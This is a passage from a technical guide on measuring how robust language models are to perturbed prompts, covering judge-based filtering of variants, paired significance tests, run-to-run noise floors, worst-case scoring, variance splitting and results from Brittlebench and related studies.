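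| Prepared speech | 94% | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| Write numbers as words | not reported | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| Move the question to the front | not reported | 3.0% | 23.3% |

Filtering removed 27% of the compressed questions and reduced the measured loss by 38%, so much of the original loss probably came from rewrites that changed the question's meaning. The remaining 14.9% loss could be too high or too low, because the judge misses some invalid rewrites and may have rejected valid ones that were hard.

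The last row makes no sense as a result about models. Moving the question to the front changes only the order, yet the loss grew almost eightfold after filtering, and the paper doesn't explain why. If the rejected variants caused no net loss, the approved ones could make up only about 3.0 / 23.3, or 13%, of the total, which is about 26 of the 200 questions in each benchmark. A judge that rejected the other 87% would have failed to follow its instruction to disregard order. A calculation error is just as plausible, so the figure isn't good evidence that reordering is harmful.

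Writing "12" as "twelve" doesn't change a question's meaning, but filtering removed four-fifths of the small loss in the row for numbers. This may be noise, or the judge may have rejected valid variants that the tested models also found hard.

Tang and Qu found strong evidence of such a selection effect. Among sentence pairs whose labels people supported, ten open models scored 18.9 points lower on the pairs that an LLM validator rejected than on those it accepted. Removing all the rejected pairs raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number at random did not change it. In Quebec French, the validator rejected 426 pairs, only 85 of which had labels that people didn't support. The effect appeared again in Dutch, with a gap of 13.4 points, in a test whose whole procedure Tang and Qu had fixed in advance. The ranking of the models barely changed, so filtering mainly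 distorted their absolute scores.

In a perturbation test, the same bias could hide a real weakness in the model. Suppose a model answers 80% of the originals and 77% of 900 valid variants correctly, and a judge wrongly rejects 90 of those variants. If the 90 are typical, the model's accuracy on the rest stays at 77%. If its accuracy on the 90 is 18.9 points lower than on the rest, its accuracy on the rest is 78.9%, and the apparent loss shrinks from 3 points to 1.1. Comparing the remaining variants with only their own originals corrects for questions that were already hard, but not for edits that confuse both the judge and the tested model.

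### An order for the checks

1. Remove duplicates and variants with an edit distance of 0, and read the ones with the largest distances for each operator. These often reveal software bugs.
2. Compare numbers, formulas and negations between item and variant. For operators that change a number on purpose, check the recomputed answer instead.
3. Run a grammar check only on operators that should produce fluent text.
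4. Choose a judge from a different developer than both the tested models and the model that wrote the variants, and give it some known good and bad variants. The bad ones should be subtle, such as a missing "not" or "more than" in place of "at least".
5. Run the judge on every variant, but use its verdicts to sort the variants into two groups instead of deleting the rejected ones.
6. Have people check a random sample from each group, separately for each operator where possible.
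7. Report the loss on all variants, on those the judge accepted, and on those that people confirmed. Also report the loss after removing as many variants at random as the judge rejected.

Checking samples of both the rejected and the accepted variants shows how well the judge worked. Suppose it rejects 200 of the 2,600 variants, and people check 100 from each group and find that 60 of the rejected variants and 3 of the accepted ones are invalid. The estimated number of invalid variants is 0.60 × 200 + 0.03 × 2,400 = 192. The judge caught an estimated 120 of these, or 63%, and wrongly rejected about 80 valid variants. Because the sample of accepted variants contained only three invalid ones, the true share in that group could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%, so the judge may have caught as few as 37% of the invalid variants or as many as 89%. If that range is too wide, the tester should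 do any further checking in the accepted group.

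## Scoring a model on the variants

A model's accuracy on typo variants depends on both its robustness and the difficulty of the questions, so a score of 75% could come from a robust model or a fragile one. To separate the two effects, the tester compares the model's answer to each variant with its answer to the original question. In the 3,000-answer plan, each large category uses 300 of the 400 questions, so the tester should compare the category's score with the score on those 300 originals. Accuracy on a random 300 of the questions typically differs from accuracy on all 400 by about one percentage point, which is as large as some of the losses that typo tests try to measure.

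### Flips in both directions

Suppose a model answers 300 original questions and one typo variant of each.

| | Variant right | Variant wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 213 | 27 | 240 |
| Original wrong | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 225 | 75 | 300 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 75%. The typos make 27 correct answers wrong and 12 wrong answers correct, so the *net change*, which measures how much accuracy users lose overall, is a loss of 15 answers, or 5 points. The *total change* is 39 answers, or 13%, and measures how often the model's success depends on the wording.

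A model's average accuracy can stay almost the same even when an edit changes many of its answers. Tran tested an operator that swaps easily confused words in multiple-choice science questions and leaves the answer options untouched. Average accuracy was almost unchanged on every model, yet about fifty answers changed on each, so the operator must have made roughly 25 correct answers wrong and roughly 25 wrong answers correct.

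If a paper gives only the net loss and the total change, readers can work out the number of broken answers, which is half the sum of the two. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that typos in 20% of the characters lowered a 0.8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on HANS by 16 points and changed 28% of its decisions. If every change was between right and wrong, the typos broke 22% of the answers and repaired 6%.

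That condition matters because some researchers also count a change from one wrong answer to another as a flip. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), two models each changed about 19.5% of their answers, but one lost 6 points of accuracy and the other lost 8. The paper attributes the smaller loss to more frequent switching between wrong answers, but that model could also have corrected more of its wrong answers.

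### A paired significance test

*McNemar's test* uses only the answers that changed. If the typos had no systematic effect, each changed answer would be equally likely to go from right to wrong or from wrong to right, like a coin toss. The chance of 39 tosses splitting 27 to 12 or more unevenly is 2.4%, so the 5-point loss is probably real.

A test that ignored the pairing would treat 240 of 300 and 225 of 300 as scores from two unrelated sets of questions, and the same loss would have a p-value of 0.14. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because it removes the 261 answers that stayed the same, which don't show the direction of the effect.

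The total change also affects how certain the result is. If the typos had broken 47 answers and repaired 32, the net loss would still be 15 answers, but the p-value would be about 0.12.

For large counts, there is a simple approximation, where b is the number of broken answers and c the number of repaired ones:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The example gives 14² / 39 = 5.0.

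A tester who tries 68 harmless operators at a 5% significance threshold should expect about three false positives. Hu and colleagues correct for this with the Holm–Bonferroni method, which sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/68, the next with 0.05/67 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

### Variants of one item are not independent

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. This is reasonable with one variant per question, but with ten, a single fragile question can contribute ten broken answers.

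A standard formula estimates how much information the extra variants add. If each item has m variants and the results of two variants of the same item have a correlation of ρ, N variants are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 300 questions with ten variants each and a correlation of 0.5, 3,000 variants are worth about 545.

Yu and colleagues handled this with a *paired bootstrap* in their French benchmark. The procedure has four steps:

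1. Draw source groups at random with replacement, until there are as many as in the test. A group contains all the questions that share a source, such as one passage.
2. Keep every question in a drawn group together with its variants.
3. Calculate the change in accuracy.
4. Repeat 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval.

With this method and a correction for multiple tests, only two of their twelve accuracy losses were significant, those of the two smaller Qwen3 models at the higher edit rate. The largest Qwen3 model's accuracy barely fell, but its *Brier score* got significantly worse at both edit rates. The Brier score measures the squared error of the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers. Probabilities can reveal a small effect sooner than accuracy can, because they change even when the chosen answer stays the same.

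### The noise floor

A model's answer can change even when the question is not edited. Hu and colleagues scored the same unaltered questions twice, and 7.5% of the answers flipped, even though their models always chose the most probable next token rather than sampling. The flips came from how the software grouped questions into batches and the order in which the processors added numbers. Adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding, and a tiny difference can change the choice between two nearly tied tokens, after which the rest of the answer may diverge.

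At that rate, about 22 of the 39 flips in the 300-question example would have happened anyway. Chance flips go both ways about equally, so they add noise to the net change without biasing it. On a benchmark of 200 questions, a 7.5% flip rate means 15 flips, whose net effect has a standard deviation of √15, or about 4 answers, so accuracy typically moves by about two points between identical runs. Most of the keyboard errors that Hu and colleagues tested changed accuracy by less than this on a typical benchmark, which is why they needed five models and five seeds to measure the effects.

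Chance flips bias a test that uses only questions the model originally got right, because accuracy on those questions can only fall. If 7.5% of all answers flip and half of those go from right to wrong, a model with 61% accuracy loses about 6% of its correct answers on a second run of the unedited questions. A tester who selects questions this way should rerun the originals and subtract the loss on that run from the loss on the variants.

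The size of the floor varies between setups. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) repeated a test in which models call software functions, on three commercial endpoints at *temperature* 0, the setting that minimises randomness. Only 0.7%, 2.0% and 2.7% of the cases ever flipped. The floor is probably lower there than in Hu and colleagues' tests because a function call is much shorter than a worked solution, so it has fewer chances to diverge. Rewording the prompts had a far larger effect than rerunning them. For one model, the standard deviation of the score differences was about 58 times as large between wordings as between reruns, and for another it was about 11 times as large.

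Tasks with many steps are noisier. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), scores still varied substantially across ten identical runs of an AI agent at temperature 0. For one combination of model and software, they varied more at temperature 0 than at 0.6. Testers therefore have to measure the noise floor at the settings they use. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) makes the same recommendation after finding that its floor, about 35% at a temperature of 0.8, changed with temperature.

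An LLM judge adds its own noise to the scores. According to *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges at temperature 0 changed 2.8% and 7.9% of their verdicts when they graded the same material again. Numerical answers that a program can check avoid this problem.

Repeated runs reduce the noise. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes generating ten programs for each original prompt and ten for each altered one, then comparing how many of each ten passed. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes variance due to the model's varying answers from variance due to the choice of questions. Repeated runs reduce only the first kind, so a test with 50 questions remains imprecise however many times the tester runs it.

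### Average and worst-case scores

When each item has several variants, an *average score* is the accuracy over all of them. A *worst-case score* counts an item as correct only if the model gets every one of its variants right. If a model has a 95% chance of being right on each variant, independently of the others, its expected average score is 95%, but with ten variants per item its expected worst-case score is about 60%.

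| Variants per item | Average score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95.0% |
| 5 | 95% | 77.4% |
| 10 | 95% | 59.9% |
| 20 | 95% | 35.8% |
| 50 | 95% | 7.7% |

The model is equally good in every row. Worst-case scores from tests with different numbers of variants are therefore not comparable.

In practice, a model's results on variants of the same item aren't independent, so its worst-case score falls more slowly. If a model gets every variant right for 95% of the items and every variant wrong for the other 5%, its worst-case score stays at 95% for any number of variants. To see how much of a low score comes from the edits, a tester can also run each original ten times and count how often all ten answers are right.

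The opposite score counts an item as solved if any attempt succeeds. Jain and colleagues used it when they split the same text into tokens in different ways. The score rises as attempts are added, so a model with a 30% chance of success on each of ten independent attempts solves about 97% of the items.

An average score suits most questions about users, because a user usually types a query once. A worst-case score is more useful when a single failure has serious consequences, or when someone may deliberately try many wordings.

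### Splitting the variance

Romanou and colleagues measure sensitivity to wording with a split of the variance in a model's results. Each answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Some of the variance arises because some items are harder than others, and the rest arises because the same item gets different results in different wordings:

total variance = variance of the item averages + average variance within items

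Here are two items under four conditions, one of which is the original.

| Item | Original | Typos | Extra spaces | Paraphrase | Average | Variance within item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Scores of 0 and 1 that average p have a variance of p(1 − p). Six of the eight answers are right, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The two item averages are each 0.25 away from the overall average of 0.75, so the variance between items is 0.25² = 0.0625. The average variance within items is (0 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.125. These two parts add up to the total of 0.1875.

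Romanou and colleagues call the share that comes from wording the *brittleness score*. Here it is 0.125 / 0.1875, or 67%.

They ran each variant once, so the wording part also contains chance. A model that gets item B right half the time, however the question is worded, could easily produce the pattern 1, 0, 1, 0. The wording part is therefore an upper bound on the effect of wording. Separating wording from chance would require running each variant several times and adding a third part, the variance between identical runs, to the formula.

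If a model gets a question right with probability s, two runs of that question disagree with probability 2s(1 − s), which is twice the variance of a single answer. The 7.5% floor on the flip rate therefore implies an average variance of 0.0375 from chance alone. For a model with 61% accuracy, the total variance is about 0.238, so about 16% of it would come from chance but be counted as brittleness.

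The researchers point out that invalid variants and a harsher set of operators also increase the wording part. The score can be used to compare models on the same variants, but it isn't a fixed property of a model.

### What Brittlebench found

Brittlebench, a benchmark by Romanou and colleagues, applies 15 operators from four families to existing tests. They ran GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight Llama and Qwen models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each family, they report the loss from its most harmful operator. The table also gives each family's average loss across its operators, calculated from their detailed results. Losses are in percentage points, and a negative loss is a gain.

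| Family (operators) | Claude, worst | Claude, average | GPT-5, worst | GPT-5, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word edits, such as typos and split words (6) | 6.5 | 3.2 | 9.3 | 5.5 |
| Padding with quotation marks, spaces or new lines (3) | 1.9 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Added context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase (3) | 1.6 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Paraphrases by an LLM (3) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

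Choosing the worst of six operators makes word edits look about twice as harmful as they are on average. It also unfairly penalizes word edits relative to the other families, which have only three operators each. Padding shows the problem most clearly, since Claude lost 1.9 points on the worst operator but gained slightly across all three.

The results also vary widely between benchmarks. When the researchers resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% interval for the worst word edit was 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5. There is good evidence that word edits do harm, but only weak evidence that they harm GPT-5 more than Claude.

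The largest average loss that the abstract reports is about 21 points. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest Llama model, fell from 43.5% to 21.9% when five quotation marks were added to each end of the prompt. Typos lowered the same model's score by 9.3 points. A reader would be unlikely to predict this difference from looking at the two edits, which is a good reason to test some edits that seem harmless.

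On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, word edits cut the accuracy of one Qwen model from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model copied the split words into its code, writing "numbe r" for "number", and the code no longer ran. This is still a failure, but it reflects copying more than misunderstanding. Hu and colleagues altered only the plain-English descriptions in the same benchmark and measured losses of less than 3 points for every kind of typing error.

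Wording accounts for about half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones, as measured by the brittleness score. It accounts for over half on MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while item difficulty dominates on the other four benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models have reached a similar level on MMLU and GPQA, so they now differ mainly in robustness. Guessing is a more plausible explanation for GPQA, because its questions are hard for most of these models and a guess can easily change with the wording. Yu and colleagues found that broken answers were most common where the model's top two choices had been nearly tied before the edit.

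#### Rankings

Applying a single operator changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. The ranking counts as changed even if only two neighbouring models swap places, and some models had similar scores. For example, the two Llama models with 70 billion parameters were less than two points apart on the original questions.

The rank correlations measure how far the rankings moved. With six models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking gives a correlation of 0.94. The correlation averaged 0.82 for typos, equivalent to about three such swaps, and 0.63 for added new lines. With several worked examples in the prompt, the correlations rose to 0.95 for typos and 0.74 for new lines. Romanou and colleagues don't report how often a rerun of the unaltered benchmarks would reorder the models, so some of the 63% may be noise.

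#### Pairs of edits

One study applied two operators in sequence to MMLU questions and tested Qwen3-8B on the results. Some pairs lowered accuracy by as much as 45 points, far more than either edit alone. The second edit rarely offset the drop in accuracy from the first. The order of the edits also affected how far accuracy fell.

This result comes from one model on one benchmark, with high edit rates. The typo operator alone targets half of the words. Some of the doubly edited questions were probably unreadable, and the validity checks on Brittlebench covered only single edits.

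#### Step-by-step reasoning

Claude Opus 4.5 also answered the benchmarks with an instruction to reason step by step. Three kinds of word edit lowered its accuracy by 2.79 points without the instruction (from 92.00% to 89.21%) and by 2.38 points with it (from 93.02% to 90.64%). The instruction reduced the loss by about 15%.

The researchers used McNemar's test to compare the two ways of answering. In 83,870 comparisons, reasoning turned 3,413 wrong answers into right ones and 1,454 right answers into wrong ones. The test statistic is (1,959 − 1)² / 4,867 = 787.7, far larger than chance would plausibly produce. The comparisons probably include several versions of each question, so they aren't independent and the evidence is somewhat weaker than the statistic suggests. The result also concerns overall accuracy, and the effect on robustness is much smaller, at 0.41 points.

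### Newer models

Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and comparable tests of their successors are scarce. The closest is in *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026). Its random operator puts about 10,000 tokens of meaningless lower-case strings in front of a question and leaves the question unchanged.

Each model answered each original question 20 times and its variants 20 times, twice for each of ten random texts. The change in accuracy on item i is Δᵢ. *Instability* is the average of |Δᵢ|, and *worst-tail degradation* is the average drop in accuracy among the 10% of items with the largest drops. The table gives results in percentage points for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum.

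| Model | Accuracy | Net change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

DeepSeek's net change was close to zero, but it lost an average of 16 points on its worst tenth of the questions.

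Chance alone would make the last two measures positive. If a model gets a question right half the time, its accuracy on two sets of 20 answers differs by 12 or 13 percentage points on average, even if the question is unchanged. Zhang and colleagues estimated this chance difference by repeatedly drawing fake "original" and "variant" groups from the answers to the original question, and subtracted it from their figures.

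The affected questions differed from model to model, with an average correlation of 0.00 between two models' changes on MMLU-Pro. A tester therefore can't expect fragile questions found with one model to reveal another's instability. More natural texts, such as random web pages or earlier questions and answers, also caused instability, and the changes they caused had an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro. Random text can therefore show that a model is unstable, but it identifies only some of the questions that natural text would disrupt.

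Reasoning helped more here than in Brittlebench. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step cut its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. For GPT-5.4, a low level of reasoning sharply reduced both, but more reasoning didn't reliably reduce them further. These results concern irrelevant text, so they don't settle the disagreement over typos. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy to typos with reasoning than without it.

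Tests of still newer models mostly change what the model is told. In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026), misleading follow-up messages lowered Claude Opus 5's scores by 6 to 43 points in one set of tests, depending on the task. Giving in to a misleading argument is a different weakness from misreading a typo, so these losses don't measure how robust the model is to changes in wording.

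### Comparing a rule-based score with a random one

Suppose a model's score drops 2 points when 5% of the words have rule-based typos and 5 points when 10% have random typos. The difference could come from the kind of typo, the edit rate or both. Dividing each drop by its edit rate doesn't separate the two effects, because the drops aren't proportional to the rate. In Hu and colleagues' tests, for instance, the drops stayed small until about 12% of the words contained an error.

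A comparison at unequal edit rates can still support a conclusion if the typos applied at the lower rate reduce the score more. If rule-based typos reduce it by 5 points at a 5% edit rate and random typos reduce it by 2 points at 10%, the edit rate is unlikely to explain the difference, because more typos of the same kind rarely do less harm.

The rates should be those the operators achieved, not those the tester requested. Protected words lower the actual rate, and a minimum of one edit per question raises it for short questions. Yu and colleagues aimed for 5% and measured 5.00% for the lighter keyboard slips and 5.10% for the heavier apostrophe errors, so the two sets can be compared fairly even though they belong to different intensity levels.

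Even at equal rates, an operator that produces more invalid variants can make the model look less robust. In the earlier example, the model's accuracy was 47 points higher on valid variants than on invalid ones. If 10% of the random variants and 2% of the rule-based ones were invalid, accuracy would be 0.08 × 47 ≈ 3.8 points lower on the random variants, even if the model handled valid variants of both kinds equally well.

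The cleanest comparison applies both operators to the same words of the same items, with the same number of edits. The original score then cancels out:

(random − original) − (rule-based − original) = random − rule-based

The tester can compare the two variants of each item directly in a two-by-two table of right and wrong answers, then run McNemar's test on the items where the model gets only one variant right. Testing each variant separately against the original can mislead. If random typos lower the score by 3 points with a p-value of 0.03 and rule-based typos lower it by 2 points with a p-value of 0.10, only the first loss is significant, but the one-point difference between them may easily be chance.
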